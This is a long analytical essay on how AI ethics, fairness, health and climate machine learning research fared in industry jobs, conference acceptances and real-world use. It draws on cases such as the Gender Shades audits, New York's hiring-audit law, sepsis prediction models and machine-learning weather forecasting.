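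Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's principles. It had about 30 members in 2020. In October 2022, Microsoft moved most of them to other teams, leaving seven, and in March 2023 it closed the team during a round of 10,000 layoffs. According to press reports, former members said that this left nobody to turn broad principles into product designs, and that executives were in a hurry to get OpenAI's models to customers. Microsoft replied that it had added people doing such work elsewhere. In May 2023, it said nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time.

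Both accounts of Microsoft could be accurate, because a company can employ more people on responsible AI in total while closing the team best placed to object to a product. It is publicly known where a few prominent members of the two teams went, but not where most of the others did, so the share who left the field is unknown.

### Working in a company ethics team

These jobs have problems besides layoffs. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Companies judged and promoted staff by measures such as revenue and user numbers, and it was hard to show that an ethics review had improved either. Some reviews would also have delayed a launch. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better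 product.

Frequent reorganisations made this worse because ethics staff had little formal authority and depended on personal relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee had started a company's AI ethics work but left because they feared having to blow the whistle on a harmful product without protection. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people to get 25 interviews, and some declined because of confidentiality agreements, so the sample may miss some of the worst and best experiences.

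These jobs have since become more established. Deng and colleagues found that early studies mostly described individuals who took up fairness work on their own initiative, while studies from 2023 onwards describe specialist engineers, designers and policy analysts. Some companies now test for fairness routinely, and some employees' performance targets include documenting how a model behaves. In one of the few studies to go back to the same people, 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023 thought their industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

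However, more than 120 of the 161 studies in the review mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. The review describes teams as severely understaffed, and jobs in design and policy as especially insecure. Some practitioners said that colleagues avoided the work because other projects had more resources. The review came out in August 2026 but covers studies only up to August 2025, so it misses the most recent changes.

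Interview studies may also make the field look more stable than it is if they recruit only people who still have these jobs. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) reduced this problem by including people who had worked in AI ethics at any time in the previous three years. Its 26 interviews took place amid repeated layoffs, and it notes that contractors and volunteers do a significant part of the work.

Regulation seems to help with retention. In several of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners got support from managers by pointing to privacy law or the EU's AI Act, because companies need staff who know how to comply. Demand from customers had a similar effect. Start-ups were the hardest places to do this work, since many were struggling to survive and could not spare anyone for it.

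## How much of this work entered mainstream machine learning?

Papers at mainstream venues count heavily in hiring, so the careers of fairness, health and climate specialists depend partly on what those venues accept. There are good figures for AI safety and for AI ethics, the wider field that includes fairness. There are almost none for climate and health, where the main evidence is an argument by leading researchers that reviewers undervalue applied work.

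### Sorting 69,290 papers

The best figures come from Silva and Serena Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), which covers 69,290 main-track papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Seven are mainstream venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL, the general AI conference AAAI, and two more language-processing conferences. The other three specialise in ethics. FAccT, AIES (a conference on AI, ethics and society) and the much smaller EAAMO together published only 2.5% of the papers. The collection seems nearly complete, since it has 206 FAccT papers for 2025 and the conference's own figures imply 207 in the proceedings.

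Silva and Oduro used language models to sort the papers by title and abstract alone. In the first stage, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, the reliability of ordinary models, or everything else. They instructed it to choose ethics or safety when unsure, because the second stage could remove papers that did not belong but could not recover ones already dropped. This left 8,374 candidates. In the second stage, a variant of the same model, given a longer prompt, classified the ethics or safety concern in each candidate as the paper's main goal, an equal goal or a side note. Excluding the papers where it was a side note left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

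Ethics here means research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Safety means research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems to prevent misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. This definition is deliberately narrow and follows the one in AI companies' safety frameworks. For example, research on protecting an image classifier from misleading inputs counts as reliability, but the same kind of research on a chatbot counts as safety.

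To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran both stages on samples with a second model, Gemma 4. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep after the first stage. They agreed 85% of the time on whether the concern was central enough, but most candidates pass that test, so two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.46. One author then judged 131 disagreements by hand and agreed with the study's label in 96 of them (73%). These checks would not catch papers that both models got wrong.

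The choice of definition probably matters more than such errors. In a 2026 study of co-authorship between the two fields, Roytburg and Miller had already sorted papers from many of the same conferences, using a broader definition of safety. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, only 27% were in Silva and Oduro's safety class, and most of the others were in reliability or the general class. The two studies agreed much more on ethics, with an overlap of 81%.

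Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety research leaves out anti-Black racism, and they trace the safety movement's intellectual roots partly to eugenics. Silva did most of the work during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics. Silva and Oduro set out three expectations and said which results would contradict each, and all three held. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, for instance, and none names Black communities. But they classify most research on social bias in language models as ethics rather than safety, which partly explains this result, as they acknowledge. Readers who reject the argument about racism can still use the yearly counts.

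### Counts and shares

The ten conferences together accepted 2.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so almost any subject could report impressive growth. The last column shows how many papers each field would have had in 2025 if its share had stayed the same:

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2025 at the 2020 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 923 |
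| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 99 |

The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, while the conferences grew from 6,946 papers to 20,160. If ethics had kept the same share of papers, its number would have risen to 923, so the growth of the conferences accounts for about two thirds of the 895 extra papers. The other third reflects a larger share, but that increase may be mostly fluctuation, since the share stayed at roughly 5–7% throughout.

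The growth of the conferences explains only 65 of the 1,248 extra safety papers. Safety's share of papers rose about thirteenfold, mostly at the end of the period. The conferences had 160 safety papers in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025, when safety overtook ethics.

Part of this rise may come from the rule about chatbots and image classifiers. As researchers moved from vision models to language models, some will have moved from the reliability class to the safety class without changing what they do. This is most likely in the categories concerned with attacking, defending and restricting models, which grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. With all of these categories excluded, safety still rises sixfold, from about 0.4% of accepted papers to about 2.5%. This check is strict, because it also excludes a lot of work that was clearly not relabelled.

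Shares can also mislead. Agent foundations, a theoretical branch of safety research, grew from about six papers to about eight, but its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the rest of safety research grew much faster.

The mainstream venues have also taken up some kinds of safety research much more than others. Three topics make up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability, or trying to work out what happens inside a model (761 papers); red-teaming, or looking for ways to make a model misbehave (422); and training methods for alignment (398). Only 28 papers in six years were mainly about scheming and deception, controlling untrusted models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. That count understates the research on those subjects, partly because Silva and Oduro left out dataset tracks, where a new test for dangerous capabilities might well appear. Safety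 researchers also often publish outside peer review, in preprints and blog posts, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*.

### Did fairness researchers withdraw into their own conferences?

The ethics conferences published 40% of all ethics papers in 2020–22 but only 32% in 2023–25, even though they grew slightly faster than the mainstream conferences, from 138 papers in 2020 to 459 in 2025. If the founding of FAccT had drawn fairness researchers away from the mainstream, this share should have risen.

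Ethics' share of mainstream papers also grew little. Ethics made up 4.2% of papers at the seven mainstream venues in 2025, and the study's totals imply an average of 4.1% over the previous five years. Safety made up 6.4% in 2025. The gap between the two fields partly reflects where researchers can publish. Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference exclusively for their field, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, and 97% of the safety papers appeared at mainstream venues. Across all ten conferences, the two fields were almost equal in 2025.

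The number of ethics papers also varies widely by topic. At NeurIPS and ICML, almost half of the ethics papers are about privacy, which has its own mathematical tradition and was never the FAccT community's main subject. Papers on fairness and discrimination make up 42% of ethics papers, or 2.6% of all papers at the ten conferences. Governance, participation and accountability are common topics at FAccT and AIES but rare at machine learning conferences.

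Research on race entered the mainstream least. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers with a substantial focus on race. Of these, 139 (55%) appeared at the three ethics conferences and 85 at language-processing conferences. The other 30 were among the roughly 53,000 papers published at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI.

So the mainstream venues accepted the parts of ethics research that look most like machine learning. Safety research fits this pattern too. About 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers, while studies of people, audits and evidence from deployed systems each appear in about 1% of safety papers or fewer. A reviewer used to comparing benchmark scores can assess a typical safety paper without learning to judge a new kind of evidence. This doesn't prove that familiar methods caused the growth, because chatbots became popular in the same years and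 many more people may have submitted safety papers.

### The missing figures for climate and health

No comparable series has turned up for climate or health papers. Silva and Oduro's data can't provide one because their general class mixes scientific applications with other work.

Conferences' own subject categories are too broad to help much. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) counts ICLR 2024 papers by the main subject their authors chose. It lists 535 under fairness, safety and privacy, and 312 under physics, chemistry, biology and similar sciences. A climate paper could be among the 312, or its authors could have filed it under computer vision. The counts also don't show how many papers were accepted. The listed categories add up to over 4,700 papers, more than twice as many as ICLR accepted that year, so they must include rejected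 ones.

Someone could produce the missing series fairly easily by running the same abstracts through a language model with new definitions. Deciding what to count would be harder, because climate research will look much larger if it includes weather forecasting, as will health research if it includes protein design.

### Do reviewers hold applied work back?

*Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues, 2024) argued that mainstream venues were rejecting good applied work for bad reasons. It distinguishes methods-driven researchers, who look for general algorithms and compare them on a few standard datasets, from application-driven researchers, who start from a real task and its constraints and design the method and the test to match.

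Mapping land cover from satellite images and identifying animals in photographs are both image classification, but each has a requirement that a standard accuracy score doesn't measure. Land-cover models have to process huge areas, often with limited computing power, so the amount of computation they need matters as well as their accuracy. Ecologists who count animals need to know how uncertain each identification is, because they use the results in population models. In many problems with satellite data, a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, does better than well-known vision models.

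Rolnick and colleagues list four complaints that applied researchers often get from reviewers:

- The paper uses unfamiliar benchmarks. Reviewers ask for results on standard datasets even when those have little in common with the real data.
- The method has limited applicability. Some reviewers apply this to a whole field, such as agriculture or health care.
- The method is too simple. Yet simplicity may be the aim if a small organisation has to run it.
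- The method is not innovative. Some reviewers even reason that if it works so well, someone must have done it before.

They argue that hiring and teaching make the problem worse. Applied projects often require a new dataset and months of work with the people who will use the result, so applied researchers tend to publish fewer papers, and not always at the venues that hiring committees recognise. Many senior applied researchers secured a job by doing more conventional research before they took up applied work. Students learn algorithms in isolation and practise on datasets that someone else has cleaned. They hear a lot about careers in academia and the technology industry but little about public-sector jobs in areas such as weather, energy and transport.

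All of this is plausible, but the paper has no data on how often reviewers make these complaints or whether applied papers are rejected more often than others. Its authors also have a stake in the issue. They include Rolnick and Priya Donti, who led the 2019 climate survey, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, who helped found two of the specialist health venues.

A fair test of whether reviewing puts climate papers at a disadvantage would need submissions and review scores by topic, along with some independent judgement of quality. A count of accepted papers wouldn't be enough either. If a conference accepts 100 climate papers, that could be a quarter of 400 submissions, which is about the usual acceptance rate, or 10% of 1,000. Only the lower rate would suggest a problem with reviewing, and even then the papers might have been weaker.

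The first complaint has some indirect support. Most of the health papers that McDermott and colleagues examined used only one dataset, so a reviewer who expects several will find them thin. The rise of AI safety shows that mainstream reviewers will accept a new subject within two or three years. If they are biased against applied work, the reason is probably not a general dislike of new topics.

### The case for a high bar

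A general conference has good reasons to ask whether a paper interests people who work on other applications. ICML's 2025 call for papers lists application-driven research as a topic, with health care and climate among the examples, but requires "significant interest to the machine learning community". Someone who works on language models can learn something from a new way to handle scarce data, but not much from a flood forecast for one river. The hydrologists who could use that forecast are more likely to read a hydrology journal, whose reviewers can better judge whether it beats the existing one.

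Rolnick and colleagues accept part of this, saying that papers which apply an existing technique to a narrow problem often belong in journals such as *Environmental Data Science*. Their complaint is about papers that contribute a new method or a new kind of task. One of their examples is the Fourier neural operator, a type of network designed for equations of fluid flow, which others later used to predict the properties of materials. Successes like this show that some applied work turns out to be general, but not how much of it does.

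They also cite the U-Net as a reason for hiring committees to look beyond the famous conferences. This network for medical images became a standard tool even though it first appeared outside the usual machine learning venues. Its success also suggests that a very useful method can spread without being accepted at a mainstream conference, although a doctoral student looking for a job may not be able to wait for that to happen.

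Some requests for more datasets are also justified. Reviewers can reasonably ask a team that predicts sepsis to test its method on patients from a second hospital, since most published sepsis studies have skipped that check. It would make no sense to ask the same team for results on photographs of dogs. Reviewers who know the application can tell these two requests apart, which is why Rolnick and colleagues want each applied paper to have at least some reviewers with experience in its field.

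### Special tracks and new rules

Conferences have mostly responded by creating separate places for such work. NeurIPS has had a track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021, which suits communities whose main contribution is often the data. Its papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers, according to NeurIPS (2026), so authors get full archival credit. Rolnick and colleagues describe the track as a place to publish new tasks based on real applications. They also welcome AAAI's social impact track and a special issue on climate change in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, but hope that some of these workarounds will eventually become unnecessary.

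In 2026, NeurIPS renamed one of its tracks Evaluations & Datasets and widened it to cover research on evaluation itself. It now invites audits of existing datasets, critiques of benchmarks and negative results, and says a paper need not outperform earlier work. Anyone submitting a new dataset must explain which claims it can support and provide information relevant to responsible AI in a standard machine-readable format. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) warns that reviewers will see a flag on submissions without this information.

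NeurIPS says the track has grown continuously, but this growth does not appear in main-track counts like Silva and Oduro's. The track's wider scope could make such counts misleading from 2026. NeurIPS (2026) gives *Fairness Through Awareness*, a classic paper that defined fairness as treating similar individuals alike, as an example of what belongs in the renamed track. If fairness researchers follow this advice, their share of the main track could fall even if NeurIPS publishes as much of their work as before.

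NeurIPS has also changed its main track, where authors now choose one of five contribution types. One type, Use-Inspired, is for work that meets the needs of a specific application. The examples include estimating forest height and imitating a global climate model with less computation. Reviewers use the same form for all five types but interpret the criteria differently for each.

The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines for this type address the four complaints almost one by one. Reviewers should expect non-standard datasets and consider a paper's importance to the application as well as to machine learning. Ideas that are simple to use "may be especially valuable", and a new combination of existing methods can be original. But the need must come from real users outside the NeurIPS community, and authors who apply an existing method must analyse why it works or fails.

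The close match between the new guidelines and the complaints is probably not a coincidence. A post from the NeurIPS blog, reposted by Feedbagel, lists Rolnick among the five programme chairs for 2026, along with Finale Doshi-Velez and Jenna Wiens, who both work on machine learning for health. Doshi-Velez, the senior chair, put the team together after discussions with the conference's board, according to NeurIPS (2026). Because one of the people who made the complaints helped to run the conference, the guidelines are weak evidence that the complaints were correct. But they show that climate and health researchers have gained influence in mainstream machine learning that their share of accepted papers would not measure.

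It is too early to say whether the guidelines will change which papers are accepted. Rolnick and colleagues blame reviewers' interpretation of the rules more than the rules themselves. In its 2025 instructions, ICML already told reviewers that applying an idea to a new domain could be original. If NeurIPS publishes the number of submissions and acceptances for each contribution type, the figures will show whether Use-Inspired papers are accepted more or less often than the rest.

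### Impact statements

The conferences have also tried to bring ethical questions into papers on other subjects. In 2020, NeurIPS began to require a statement of each paper's broader impacts. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) mentions this as one of several signs of growing interest in AI ethics. By 2021 the conference had moved to a checklist. The completed copy in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) includes a question about whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society.

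The current checklist asks whether a paper discusses both positive and negative effects, and authors can answer no. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) answers no and explains that it briefly discusses a benefit but no harms. That is reasonable for a paper on statistics, but it shows how little the question requires.

ICML still required a separate impact statement in 2025, but when a paper's consequences were well known, authors could copy ICML's stock text word for word, which said that none of those consequences needed highlighting. Counting the papers that use this text would be an easy way to gauge how seriously authors take the requirement.

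A compulsory paragraph on social impact may not achieve much. Birhane and colleagues read 526 papers from the first four years of FAccT and AIES, and judged that even at these ethics conferences, researchers gave only shallow consideration to AI's harmful effects on marginalised groups. Optimisation researchers writing the paragraph just before a deadline are unlikely to do better.

Ethics review has somewhat more force. ICML's reviewers can flag a paper and specify the expertise needed to assess it, such as discrimination, privacy or legal compliance. Ethics reviewers then comment on the paper, but only the programme chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, which they can do in extreme cases however good the science is.

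## Was the research used outside research?

Research in all three fields has been used outside research. Fairness researchers got several companies to fix their face-analysis software. Health researchers helped build a sepsis warning system that five hospitals used, and weather forecasters now run machine learning models every day. Each field has also had disappointments, and the successes often came from people outside the organised communities.

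### Fairness: an audit that companies acted on

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), presented at the first FAT* conference in February 2018, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. In two existing test sets, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, and only 4.4% and 7.4% were darker-skinned women, so a program could fail on most of these women and still get a good overall score.

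Buolamwini and Gebru collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and their official photographs are public. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type. The portraits should have been easy to classify, since the subjects posed in much the same way. Yet all three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with a maximum of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

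In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then tested whether publishing these results had made a difference. They ran new versions of the three programs on the same faces, along with programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
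| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released updates within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, did badly, which suggests public embarrassment helped. The comparison isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored a year earlier. The photographs were also available to download, so a company could have tuned its program to them. Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of its software.

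The larger worry was whether the police should use face recognition, and guessing gender more accurately does not settle that. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. The audits gave campaigners good evidence, but the protests probably determined the timing.

FAT* gave the first audit peer review and an audience, but the study's design probably mattered more. The study named competing companies, gave journalists a number they could print, and exposed a fault that engineers could fix within months.

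### Fairness: New York's law on hiring software

New York City tried to make this kind of audit compulsory. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio is the women's selection rate divided by the men's, which is 40%/50%, or 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", which is decades older than FAccT, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York's law requires employers to publish the figures but not to meet the rule.

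Few employers seem to have published audits or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a human conclusion. Two employers can therefore have different obligations for the same program, depending on how much weight they say they give it. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided the law does not apply, or is ignoring it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did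 not apply to them. One said it had stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs, so the law had at least some effect.

Employers also have a good reason to withhold a bad result. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. In interviews for a related study, auditors said that many tools on the market fail that test, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Interviews are limited evidence, but these are consistent with employers withholding bad results.

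The published figures can also be misleading. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Most reported ratios that would pass the four-fifths rule, but many applicants had not stated their sex or race. Suppose another 20 women applied for the job in the example, left the question about sex blank, and were all rejected. The true selection rate for women would be 40 of 120, or 33%, and the true ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67, but the audit would still report 0.8.

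The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was badly prepared to enforce the law. Its commissioner told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department had also received few complaints. One possible reason comes from a state audit in December 2025, which found that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

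The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the list of companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. So the department used outside research as a list of employers to check. Since all 32 had published an audit, the list could not lead the department to any employer that had not.

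The department accepted most of the state's recommendations but declined to look proactively for violations. It has since become more ambitious. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and a research division, who has taken an interest in algorithmic decisions as well as prices and subscriptions. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated tools affect employees. Better enforcement would help, but the law's definition would still let employers decide whether the law covers them.

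### How FAccT's own members saw its influence

Fairness researchers had mostly neglected the problem that undermined New York's law. Laufer and colleagues studied FAccT's first four years and found that work on accountability centred on technical auditing tools and industry standards, and that little of it covered regulation or how to enforce it.

They read and classified 224 papers, including 38 short abstracts that the conference had not formally published. Software sorted the full papers by vocabulary and grouped papers that cited one another, as a check on the researchers' own reading. A paper could belong to several topics:

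| Topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 69% |
| Transparency | 26% |
| Accountability | 26% |
| Long-term impact | 17% |
| Other, such as privacy | 31% |

About 61% of the papers came from science and engineering and 30% from the humanities, social sciences and arts. Law accounted for 10%, close to its share in 2026, although the categories differ. Only 23 papers collected original data, while 75 used an existing dataset such as Adult Income or COMPAS. Researchers who use COMPAS, which contains records of past defendants, have no particular need to talk to a court.

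Laufer and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers. The 60 who replied rated the conference 3.95 out of 5 on average for exposing them to other disciplines, but were generally disappointed by its broader impact. They considered algorithm development intellectually strong, but rated its benefit to society below that of three other topics. Among areas of application, they scored criminal justice and hiring highest for impact, and education and online advertising lowest.

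Some respondents blamed insularity, saying that researchers kept improving technologies without asking whether anyone should use them, and spent too little time with the people affected. Others complained about narrow mathematical definitions of fairness, which a company could satisfy and then use to defend what it was already doing. A few had the opposite complaint, that the conference had come to focus too much on criticism and not enough on building things.

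A 6.5% response rate is too low to show how common these views were. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, and these respondents selected themselves. Of the 54 who described their politics, two thirds chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian", but without the same information about the other 858 people, there is no way to tell whether that was typical.

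The larger problem is that the survey asked researchers about their influence, not the people who might have used their work. A researcher may not know that a bank changed its lending model after reading a paper, or may overestimate the influence of a famous paper. The survey also took place before New York's law came into force. The survey is good evidence that some committed members were disappointed, and it provides a useful list of their reasons.

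### Health: many authorised devices, uneven evidence

Medical AI products need a regulator's permission to be sold, so there is an official count of them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, about three quarters of them in radiology. Most reached the market after their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to devices already on sale, which often does not require a new trial on patients.

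In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) looked for published tests of 521 of these devices on patient data and found none for 226 (43%). Only 22 had been through a randomised trial, the most reliable way to find out whether patients benefit. Some makers may have given the FDA evidence that they never published, but a hospital deciding what to buy can't read it.

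Authorisation is also a poor measure of use. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2024) searched US insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for procedures that use AI. Only two had more than 10,000 claims, one for assessing coronary artery disease and the other for detecting eye damage from diabetes. Claims data leave out software that hospitals pay for from their general budgets, such as many tools that help radiologists decide which scan to read first. Even so, doctors evidently don't use most authorised products just because they are authorised.

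### Health: two ways to predict sepsis

Epic, the largest supplier of electronic patient records to US hospitals, included a sepsis model in its software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. A hospital that already used Epic could switch it on without a separate system or a new supply of data. This is a big advantage because hospital data can be hard to work with. Adibi and colleagues report that participants at the 2024 ML4H roundtables described records with events out of order and hospital systems that made it hard to line up data from different sources.

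Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on their own hospital's patients. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) studied 38,455 hospital stays, in 2,552 of which the patient developed sepsis. At the alert threshold they examined, the model:

- flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total
- caught 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%
- missed the other 1,709 cases
- raised a false alarm in 6,128 stays.

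Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors and nurses who get that many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

The study also measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who went on to develop sepsis than to one who did not. It did so in 63% of such pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and the 76–83% reported in Epic's documents. Epic replied that the researchers had not followed its recommendation to tune the model to their hospital. That may explain part of the gap, but many hospitals may not have tuned the model either.

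In 2022, Epic released a revised model with a new definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The new version also relied less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. That reliance had been a serious flaw, because a warning based on a prescription for sepsis comes too late to be much use.

A later Michigan study of the original model, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), showed how much this kind of flaw matters. The model ranked 87% of pairs correctly based on predictions from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, for predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a common first step when they suspect sepsis. The senior author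 was Jenna Wiens, one of the health researchers among the NeurIPS programme chairs for 2026.

The more encouraging case began with shared data from an earlier version of MIMIC. In 2015, Suchi Saria's group at Johns Hopkins University used the data to train a score that identified patients at risk of septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, typically more than a day before the shock began. The group then worked with clinicians to develop a warning system called TREWS, which five hospitals used between 2018 and 2020.

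Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they got antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours than when they did not. This was not a randomised trial, and staff who respond quickly to an alert may be more attentive in other ways or have fewer patients to look after. Saria also founded a company that sells the system. But the study measured deaths in working hospitals, which matter much more than a model's score on old records.

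The health community supplied the data for Saria's first model, and its members showed what was wrong with Epic's. Johns Hopkins could deploy its model because the researchers worked with the hospitals that would use it. Most academic groups that publish a sepsis model built on MIMIC data don't have a hospital partner like this.

### Climate: forecasters changed their methods

Weather forecasting is the clearest case of outside use in the three fields. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its own machine learning model, AIFS, into daily operation beside its physical model. In July, it added a version that produces many alternative forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is. ECMWF reported that accuracy improved by up to 20% on some measures and that making a forecast used about a thousand times less energy.

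The energy saving is real but easy to exaggerate. AIFS uses a coarser grid, with points about 30 kilometres apart rather than the physical model's nine, and the figure leaves out the energy used for training. ECMWF also still runs the physical model, which it uses with a vast supply of observations to produce the estimate of the current atmosphere that AIFS needs.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration followed in December 2025 with a global model that uses about 0.3% of the computing power of its conventional equivalent. The agency built it by training Google DeepMind's GraphCast further on the agency's own data. The new model improved forecasts of tropical storm tracks but was worse at predicting the storms' strength.

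Large companies did much of the work that persuaded forecasters. Nvidia, Huawei and Google DeepMind released the best-known models in 2022 and 2023, and ECMWF ran several of them experimentally before its own model was ready. But an important early design came from one researcher, Ryan Keisler, who showed in 2022 that a network trained on a single graphics processor could make respectable global forecasts. GraphCast and the first version of AIFS used a similar kind of network.

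The organised climate community played a smaller part. Climate Change AI did not build or fund these models, though it may have introduced some researchers to the subject. WeatherBench was a more direct link because one of its lead authors, Peter Dueben, worked at ECMWF. The forecasters also had ERA5 and decades of practice at comparing models. They could run a new model beside the old one for months and switch it off if it did badly.

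### Climate: slower progress in electricity and buildings

Electricity grid operators have also adopted machine learning for forecasting. Open Climate Fix, a British non-profit, supplies solar power forecasts to the control room of Britain's grid operator. The operator can compare these with other forecasts and still decide which power plants to run. Letting a learned model make that decision would be much riskier, because a rare mistake could cause a blackout for which the operator would be responsible.

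Researchers have let software control equipment in buildings, with fairly good results. Luo and colleagues (2022), a team from DeepMind and partners, tested software that ran the cooling equipment at two commercial sites. It cut energy use by about 9% at one and 13% at the other. Companies now sell similar products, but most of the published savings figures come from the sellers. Each building has different equipment and sensors, so a method that works in one may need weeks of adjustment in the next. Owners may also have little reason to buy such a product if their tenants pay the energy bills.

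Climate Change AI uses its grants to try to connect researchers with users earlier. Of the 12 projects it announced in April 2026, one includes ISO New England, which operates the electricity grid in six US states, and another includes Costa Rica's health ministry. The grid project will estimate how much pollution results from using more electricity in a particular place. A company could use these estimates to decide where to build a factory or when to charge its vans. Another project will test whether Croppie, a tool for farmers, makes them more resilient to climate change.

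These projects are too recent to have results. A partner's name on a grant is also weaker evidence of use than a decision to use the finished tool. ISO New England, for example, may learn a lot from the research without changing how it runs the grid. Climate Change AI says the programme is meant to speed up the path from research to deployment, so a natural follow-up would ask each partner, two years after the grant ends, whether it still uses what the project made.

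### What the successful cases had in common

In the successful cases, someone with the authority to act wanted the result. ECMWF could change its own forecasts, Johns Hopkins could change how its hospitals responded to sepsis, and Microsoft could retrain its own software. New York's regulator also had legal authority, but it had no specialist staff and little interest in doing the job. The employers it regulated had more to lose from publishing a bad audit than from not publishing one.

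The successful users could also check whether the change worked. Forecasters know within days whether a storm arrived, and anyone could rerun the face-analysis programs on the same photographs. It is much harder to check whether a hiring tool is fair, because an employer rarely learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

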